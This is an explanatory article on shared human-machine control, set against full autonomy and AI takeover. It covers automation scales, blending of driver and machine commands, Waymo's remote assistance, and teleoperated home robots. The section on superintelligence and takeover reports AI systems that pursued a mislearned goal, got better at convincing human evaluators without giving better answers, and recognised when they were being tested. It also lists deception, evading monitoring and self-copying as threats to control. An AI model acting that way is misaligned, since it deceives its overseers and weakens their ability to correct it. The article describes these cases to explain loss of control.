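# Shared human and machine control in the near term, compared with full autonomy and AI takeover

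## What shared control, full autonomy and takeover mean

In shared control, a machine does part of a task and a person acts, advises or decides within the same task. For example, a car may hold its lane while the driver works the brake, or a robot may steady a surgeon's instrument. Many roboticists, and some AI researchers, expect people and machines to work mostly this way between now and about 2030; the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls such mixed groups "multiplicity". These researchers think full autonomy and takeover are further off. In full autonomy, a machine, once started, completes a task without human help. In a takeover, AI systems gain authority over society against human wishes and people cannot take it back.

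Doing a task is different from having authority over it, which means having the power to set a machine's goal, redirect it or stop it. One party can do the whole task while another holds all the authority. A single scale that runs from a little automation, through a lot, to machines in charge mixes up the two.

### The lift and the dishwasher

A machine can be fully autonomous and still be wholly under human authority, as an automatic lift is. In many public buildings an attendant once drove the lift, using a large lever and judging the speed to stop level with the floor. Now the passenger presses a button, and the machinery picks a car, moves it, stops it and opens the doors only at a floor, without human help. People still have authority over the lift because the passenger chooses the floor, firefighters have an override, and the building's owner can cut the power. Passengers arguably gained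 control when the attendant left, since they no longer had to ask anyone.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a design can have high automation and high human control at once, and gives lifts and dishwashers as examples. With a dishwasher, the user picks a programme, sensors and timers run the wash, and the user can still stop the machine to add another plate.

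People can also lack authority over quite modest automation, without any machine taking over. Authority requires knowledge of the system and a working way to switch it off, as well as formal command. Shneiderman's example is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two deadly crashes. The manual did not describe it, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch it off, so they were formally in command of the aircraft but did not know how to override this function.

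People can have authority over a machine without controlling it second by second. An airbag fires too quickly for anyone to step in, but people decided beforehand when it should fire, and they can recall it if it fires wrongly.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000, which Shneiderman reprints, the ten levels run roughly as follows:

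1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it, the computer, decides to.
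10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Up to level 5, the scale mostly measures how much of the work the computer does, but from level 6 upwards it mostly measures what the person can still prevent or find out. By definition, the top level combines full automation with the end of human authority. A lift does not fit such a scale, because it acts without waiting for approval, which would put it at level 7 or above, but still goes where the passenger sends it.

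Shneiderman objects that the scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and he finds the same flaw in the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for cars. The car levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself in every situation. At level 4, the car does all the safety-critical driving, but only in certain areas and weather. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken his levels more seriously than he expected. He, Parasuraman and Wickens had by then split each level into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). This helps describe systems such as a navigation app, which does the first two stages and suggests a route but never steers the car.

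Shneiderman's remedy uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control. He places airbags low on the control axis, so it is closer to measuring moment-by-moment control than authority.

### In the loop, on the loop, at a distance

Engineers also describe arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds a third category, human out of the loop, for a system that completes its tasks without people under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. The term describes who does the work, so a person can be out of the loop and still own the machine, as with a dishwasher.

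Supervising an automated system is harder than it sounds. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A person on the loop may have full formal authority to intervene and still notice a problem too late.

In teleoperation, a person directly steers a machine's movements from a distance. In remote assistance, the distant person responds to a machine's queries or suggests an action, and the machine keeps driving or moving itself. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Its definition of remote driving covers steering, braking or accelerating from beyond line of sight, as well as watching the road in order to intervene immediately if needed. A note to the previous version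 reads, "Remote driving is not driving automation." According to a best-practice document from AVSC (2023), remote assistance typically starts when a car meets circumstances beyond its design. The car brings itself to a low-risk state, such as a safe stop, and can request help.

BSI's definition allows a remote assistant to give the vehicle revised goals, so the assistant can have a lot of authority over a car without driving it.

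A car that gets an answer from a person during a trip is not fully autonomous on that trip, even if it is fully autonomous on the next ninety-nine because it makes them unaided. It is therefore useful to measure the intervention rate, which is how often people step in per mile, hour, task or trip. A related measure for AI agents that work on computers is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

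### Switching and blending

When a person and a machine both try to control the same movement, the designer can switch control between them, so that only one has it at any moment, or blend their commands into one. Roboticists also call switching "traded control". With cruise control, for example, the driver takes back control of the speed by touching the brake.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) set out rules for such handovers in *Flip Co-op*. While the person has control, the machine gets it only if the person asks to hand over and the machine's side moves to take it. While the machine has control, a person who reaches for it gets it for certain if the machine is also requesting a handover, and otherwise with some probability p. They describe this as giving the human higher authority, but whether it does depends heavily on p. A driver who gets the wheel only nine times out of ten when she reaches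 for it can't rely on being able to redirect the car.

Blending usually follows a short formula:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the wheels or motors, and a is the person's share, between 0 and 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) says this kind of linear blending is a de facto standard in shared control research and is widely used in assistive wheelchairs. Some papers, such as *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), use the weight for the machine's share instead, so a weight of 0.8 there means a = 0.2.

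Suppose a car is entering a right-hand bend, and the driver's input calls for 20 degrees of steering to the right while the machine's calls for 10. If a, the weight on the driver's input, is 0.7, the car steers 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 degrees. If a is 0.2, it steers 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 degrees. The driver has full control at a = 1 and the machine has full control at a = 0, which is why *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) treats switching as a special case of blending.

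If a post stands in the middle of the road, the driver might steer 15 degrees left to avoid it while the machine steers 15 degrees right. When a is 0.5, the blended command is zero and the car hits the post, though either command alone would have avoided it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that a blend can be worse than following one side. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a constant weight of 0.5, chosen by rule of thumb.

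Choosing the weight is therefore harder than writing the formula. As *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out, the right weight depends on the task, the user's skill and intention, and how uncertain the robot's own plan is. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot during its training, the person's share grows when her command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's policy is uncertain, or when she pushes hard on the controls. The method also smooths the change over time so that she can react to it. Under a similar rule, a driver who pulled the wheel hard to the left would move a towards 1 and miss the post.

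Sometimes the machine should override the person. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair user who is heading for the door of a room and is not fully aware of a robot vacuum cleaner's path. Her commands may lead to a collision. The machine's own route is safe but far from the one she wants. Blending her commands with the machine's avoids the vacuum cleaner while keeping as close as possible to her route. They also note that people usually prefer to keep as much control as they can, and may not approve of a robot that departs far from their commands.

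The weight a measures how much of the steering the human and the machine each do at a given instant. Authority belongs to whoever chose the rule that sets a and to whoever can force a to 1. A wheelchair could steer itself all afternoon (a = 0) and still be under its user's authority, provided that her stop button works.

### Superintelligence and takeover

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, although forecasters differ on where to draw the line. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI, which then speeds up research further. These terms all concern ability, so a system could be superintelligent and still be one that people could redirect or switch off whenever they liked, though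 whether anyone could keep it that way is a separate question.

Films have given people a particular image of losing control to machines. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network turns on humanity and hunts the survivors with armed robots. The worry is much older, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), though the machines in it never take control.

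Researchers mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It gives three conditions: the systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they tend to use them that way, and people have deployed them where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm. The capabilities include planning, deception, persuasion, evading monitoring and copying themselves to other computers. None of these requires a physical body. The access could be to cloud computing, financial systems or an energy grid, and permission to run code or make payments may let a system do more than a robotic arm would.

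Takeover does not require malice either. Someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine control, but the more common concern is misalignment, a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that the systems' answers were right, but the answers did not improve. The argument about takeover concerns far more capable systems with broadly similar errors in their goals, for which a shutdown would be an obstacle to achieving those goals.

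People use the phrase "loss of control" for very different things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no agreed definition. Some of the definitions they reviewed require superintelligence, while Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill from the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, so a fairly ordinary bug could qualify. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is close to losing authority over one model, and people might well regain it.

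Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Takeover, as defined above, must be permanent and affect all of society, but it does not require extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for permanent outcomes in which people survive on the margins. Takeover also differs from passive loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as people ceding control without any system working to undermine it. Passive loss is gradual and may be unintended.

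### Telling the arrangements apart

As long as a machine does what its owners want, nobody can tell by looking whether they still have authority over it. Somebody has to order a stop or a change of goal and see whether it takes effect. Even that check is weaker than it used to be, since leading AI models have begun, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to show in experiments that they can sometimes recognise a test. With that reservation, these are the observations to look for:

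| Configuration | Who does the task | Who holds authority | Observation that tells it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using tools | People, with equipment that makes no choices of its own | People | The work stops as soon as the person stops. |
| Shared control | A person and a machine, within the same task | People | Records of a single task show the machine choosing some actions and a person acting, advising or approving before the task ends. |
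| Full autonomy under human authority | The machine | People | The task finishes with no human input while it runs, and an order to stop or change goal takes effect. |
| Takeover | Mostly machines, perhaps with people working under their direction | AI systems | People across society try to stop or redirect the systems, fail, and have no remaining way to regain control. |

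## Robotaxis and the people who advise them

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service, and by November 2026 its cars worked in 15 US cities, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*. The cars drive themselves, at level 4 on the car industry's automation scale, but they can contact people on call, known as remote assistance agents, when their software is uncertain. People disagree about how much the cars depend on these agents.

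Most of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish and Waymo's agents do not watch any car continuously.

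### How a car asks for help

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van that has stopped in its lane, and the software can't tell whether the van is parked or about to move. McNamara describes roughly this sequence:

1. The driving software sends a request for help. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question.
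3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the van. The whole exchange takes seconds on average.
4. In the meantime the software still controls the car and keeps making its own decisions. If the van drives off, the question has answered itself.
5. When an answer does arrive, the software compares it with what the sensors show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
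6. The agent goes back to a pool and waits for a request from any car.

McNamara says the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Some have little to do with driving, such as requests to check whether the cabin is empty or clean. In his example of the fifth step, a car held back from a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. If a car loses its connection to the agents, the software should find a safe place to pull over.

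Most of the other companies describe something similar. May Mobility's agents can also approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, which puts a human in the loop for those manoeuvres.

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can advise a car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, a staff member may drive the car directly. The takeover can begin only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere the letter specifies a standstill), and the software caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive.

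That last resort is teleoperation, which people also use to steer some home robots from a distance. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. McNamara says nobody has used it outside training. Doing so would arguably count as remote driving under BSI's definition, which includes accelerating a vehicle from beyond line of sight.

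The difference between advising and driving matters most when the connection is slow. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, who work in the Philippines. If an agent there tried to steer a car going 30 mph, the car would travel about 3.4 metres before the image arrived. The steering command would take as long to get back, bringing the total to nearly 7 metres. At Tesla's cap of 10 mph, the car would travel a little over 2 metres during the same round trip. For an agent who is only saying whether a lane is closed, the delay matters far less than the seconds spent looking at the picture.

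### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week the cars drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

- 3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours
- 11,760 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes of agent duty time per ride

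If the figure of 70 is right, 1.8 minutes is the maximum, because Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides. All of these figures come from the company.

Waymo has roughly 17 moving cars per agent if the cars average 20 mph, which is only a guess. At that speed, driving 4 million miles takes 200,000 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the 11,760 agent-hours. No one can steer 17 cars at once, so if Waymo's figures are even roughly right, its robotaxis are not being driven remotely.

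Duty time is a poor guide to how often people step in, because it includes the time agents spend waiting. It also includes work other than driving advice. Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which is part of the 70, deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

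Estimating the number of answers from duty time requires knowing how long an answer takes and how busy the agents are. Assuming 20 seconds per answer, Waymo's published figures are consistent with both about five answers per ride, if the agents never paused, and about one answer for every four rides, if they spent only 5% of their time answering.

The calculation also leaves out the roadside crews who fetch cars that cannot move, and the mechanics, cleaners and charging staff who keep the fleet running. None of them help with the driving during a normal ride, but a service that needs them is still some way from running without people.

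### The rate that no company would disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote agents get involved, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of cases their input changes what the car was going to do. All seven companies declined to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation.

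Waymo called the data a trade secret. McNamara added that the number of requests isn't material to judging the system, because cars resolve most of them on their own, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. May Mobility argued that companies count these events differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but a weak reason not to publish a figure with its definition. A company could report the numbers of requests, answers and changed plans separately.

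Markey's office finds the refusals suspicious. It argues that if agents help frequently, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" and the companies are overstating their autonomy. On this reading the cars are barely autonomous, handling easy stretches of road while people get them through the rest. The companies staff their centres around the clock, which they presumably would not do if cars hardly ever needed an answer.

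The companies say the cars drive themselves almost all the time and occasionally consult someone. The staffing figures support the claim about time. At 20 mph, 10 miles of driving per ride takes half an hour, so even 1.8 minutes of agent time would be about 6% of it. TÜV SÜD, an outside certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of the centres. McNamara says it confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC's best practice and also considered whether the work was assistance or remote driving.

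Both readings could be partly right, because they measure different things. A car could drive unaided for 99% of its minutes and still need a person's help on every ride. The undisclosed rate at which agents answer driving questions would show how often rides need that help. If agents answered one question every 5 miles, the average ride would include two, and most rides would involve shared control. If they answered one every 1,000 miles, about 99 rides in 100 would be fully autonomous. The rate would also affect how to score old predictions about self-driving cars, such as those of the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

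Even the full rate of help requests would only partly show how much the cars depend on people, because an agent who confirms what a car was about to do contributes much less than one who frees a stuck car. The second half of Markey's question, about changed plans, is therefore more useful than the first. A low rate wouldn't show that the cars are safe either, because a car that misreads a situation with high confidence won't request help.

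### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

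This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The board has not yet given a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

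Markey's office cites the case against the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice. The case does weaken that assurance, because the software is less able to catch bad advice when it needs the advice more. It could reject a path through a cyclist because its sensors showed the cyclist. In this case, the software had queried the agent about what was in view, so it presumably had much less to check the answer against.

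The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The licence question is reasonable in general, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a licence valid there. But this agent was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so neither a foreign licence nor a quarter-second delay seems a likely explanation.

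The wrong answer was one incident in a longer series. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass stopped school buses, though it had installed the fix by 17 November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

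### When many cars need people at once

Seventy agents can look after 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and those waiting for answers added to the congestion.

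If an answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents can give 210 a minute. Suppose 300 cars a minute request help. The queue grows by 90 a minute, so after ten minutes 900 requests are waiting and a new one will take over four minutes to reach an agent. A car that stops for four minutes at a junction holds up the vehicles behind it, some of which may be robotaxis also waiting for an answer. The real numbers are not public, but any service with few agents and many cars has this weakness, because a power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once.

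Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, though the software had created the demand for answers. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the agents and the software treat every car as a separate case.

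Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. So the company could still command the cars even while its agents couldn't keep up with their requests for help. Afterwards it announced a software update to make cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this makes the cars rely less on human attention, which should shorten the queue in the next power cut but removes a check that Waymo originally thought worth having. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes another approach in its letter to Markey, which is to monitor how busy its remote staff are and put fewer cars on the road if they're overloaded.

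On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of other robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo at one junction. The human drivers further back gradually realised that the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

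Waymo blamed extreme congestion. In a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, it also blamed unplanned road closures. It did not mention a backlog of requests. The stranded cars needed a tow truck or a roadside crew, because a remote agent can't recharge a battery. A human taxi driver with a flat battery can at least get out, wave traffic round and talk to a police officer. Koopman made a similar point in 2024, when he said that human drivers are also "the captain of the ship".

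### Freeways, crashes and rules to late 2026

Waymo's fleet and service both grew quickly during 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, about 50% more than it had in February. The company now claims over half a million rides a week. If it still had 70 agents on duty, each would have 64 cars, and keeping the ratio at 43 cars per agent would take about 105 agents. McNamara wrote in February that requests grow more slowly than mileage. A new staffing figure would partly test that claim, even though Waymo still hasn't disclosed the intervention rate.

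The crash record is better than the year's headlines suggest. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claimed 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is the company's own comparison, but L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) provides some outside support. The newspaper analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. A falling rate does not by itself show that the cars are safer than people.

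Robotaxis have failed most clearly on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. It returned to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

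Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing for the May incidents, which attributes them to cars "failing to recognize the construction zone" or giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Remote assistance is unlikely to help with the first kind of error. A car requests help when its software detects an ambiguity, and it may not detect one if it has failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously, so nobody at the company is in a position to notice the error.

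California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway service across the US but kept operating on ordinary streets. On 19 November it issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where police direct traffic. The company was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

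The ban is also good evidence that people had authority over the fleet, since a state agency ordered all of it off a class of road and the order took effect. But police officers at the roadside had no quick way to use that authority when they needed to redirect one car within seconds. Freedom Bunker reports that on Interstate 280, several officers had to block the Waymo with their own cars, and that the California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident.

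The DMV could restrict Waymo so narrowly because rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 allow it to limit where or how a driverless fleet operates. The rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how fast an answer must arrive and who may give it. In July Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or holding up traffic at junctions, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

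## Home robots steered from a distance

The people who help NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, often steer it themselves, whereas those who advise Waymo's cars leave the steering to the software. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Its maker, 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, opened orders on 28 October 2025. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can put on a virtual-reality headset and do it with the robot's arms and hands. During this teleoperation, NEO is closer to a tool than to an autonomous machine.

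### What NEO can do alone

In 1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise a robot that can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. They also mention laundry and tidying shelves, but add that a 1X "Expert" will guide NEO through any chore it doesn't yet know. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X offers early owners only "basic autonomy" and describes the expert's job as remote supervision, which understates it, since the expert moves the robot's limbs. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests as a rule of thumb that a task that takes over 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. 1X has initially blocked all cooking, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

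In an early test by Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, NEO loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that an operator controlled the robot for all of these tasks. SMARTmania, apparently describing the same test, reports that fetching the water took over a minute, folding one piece of clothing took two minutes, and the robot nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Because a person was supplying the judgement, at least some of the slowness came from the robot's body or the controls, so better AI alone may not fix it.

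Not much has changed for customers since then. 1X started production at a factory in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 10,000 robots a year, which it plans to increase tenfold by the end of 2027. The company says customers reserved the first year's output within five days, though a reservation takes only a refundable $200 deposit. SMARTmania reports that 1X employees had priority for the first robots. The company planned to reach its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In the autumn, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* still found company plans "rather than evidence of widespread household deployment". So the best test of NEO, how much help it needs in paying customers' homes, has barely begun,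 if at all.

### What the customer agrees to

Owners have a fair amount of control over a session. They schedule it and then let the employee in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's ears change colour while a person is connected. The employee can hear the home and see it through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on a table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

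It is less clear how much a customer can refuse. According to the Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said early buyers would have to agree to let operators look into their homes so that the company could collect training data. But in published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says that anyone can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it won't sell the data or build a profile of the owner. Even an owner who refuses to let 1X train on her data must let an operator see her laundry if she wants the operator to do it.

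Recordings are arguably a bigger risk than the live view because people can share them. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to test them. Workers in Venezuela, hired to label objects in the pictures, shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had consented to data collection, but the sharing broke the companies' contracts.

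### One session, two products

A remote session completes the chore the customer is paying for and also records a person doing that chore with that robot's body. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich told a podcast that when the robot's own software fails, an operator steps in and creates very high-quality data for retraining it. He puts this data at the top of what he calls a data pyramid, above videos of people doing tasks and general internet video.

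Some companies pay for the recording alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Others, like 1X, sell both. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) starts its factory robot AIR on every job under a human operator. It says the robot typically learns the job within a month, after which the operator stays available for anything unfamiliar. This claim comes from a press release, and factory jobs are far more repetitive than housework.

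Remotely operated sessions both do the customer's chores and train the robot's software, and these two purposes can conflict. A customer wants her shirts folded quickly and may never want to see the operator again. Training benefits from odd shirts, awkward rooms and recoveries from mistakes, so the most useful sessions for training probably annoy the customer most.

Operators are also expensive. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours of an operator's time and leave nothing for the robot. If 10,000 NEOs each needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day. 1X therefore has a strong reason to stop needing operators for ordinary chores, although Børnich expects that teleoperation will never disappear entirely. He uses a NEO to attend meetings at the company while travelling.

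### From camera image to movement

The software meant to replace the operator is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. This neural network takes in the latest camera images, an instruction such as "fold the towel" and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. It then produces the next short stretch of movement, with a target for each joint. The motors move, the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats many times a second. *Helix*, from Figure, a Californian rival of 1X, describes the company's VLA, which produces continuous control signals directly, whereas some earlier models first translated movements into a set of codes.

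VLAs learn largely by imitation. Suppose a recording shows that when the towel was in a certain position, the operator bent the robot's elbow to 40 degrees. Given the same image and instruction, the model predicts 46. Training adjusts the network slightly so that its prediction moves towards 40, then does the same for millions of other moments. In its simplest form, the aim is to minimise

error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

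Every training example needs an image, an instruction and a movement. The web has billions of captioned pictures but almost no records of joint movements. Teleoperation can record the movement automatically, because every operator command passes through a computer on its way to the motors.

Even if the recordings were perfect, a small error could put the robot in a position they don't include, such as with the towel half out of its grip. The model's next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. An operator who takes over at that moment records how to recover, which helps explain why Børnich values interventions so highly.

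The variety of training data matters as well as its volume. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, retrained its 2025 model π0.5 without the data that stationary robots had collected in many different homes. The robot's success rate on familiar kinds of task fell from 83% to 57%. The rate at which it followed instructions in cases unlike the training data fell from 94% to 33%.

### The 100,000-year data gap

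According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe that training on large amounts of data, as with chatbots, will produce humanoid butlers and surgeons within a few years. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in Science Robotics, accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but argues that it will take much longer. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. Counting only words gives a feel for the scale:

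- 240 words a minute × 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 126 million words a year
- 126 million words × 100,000 years ≈ 12.6 trillion words

The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on.

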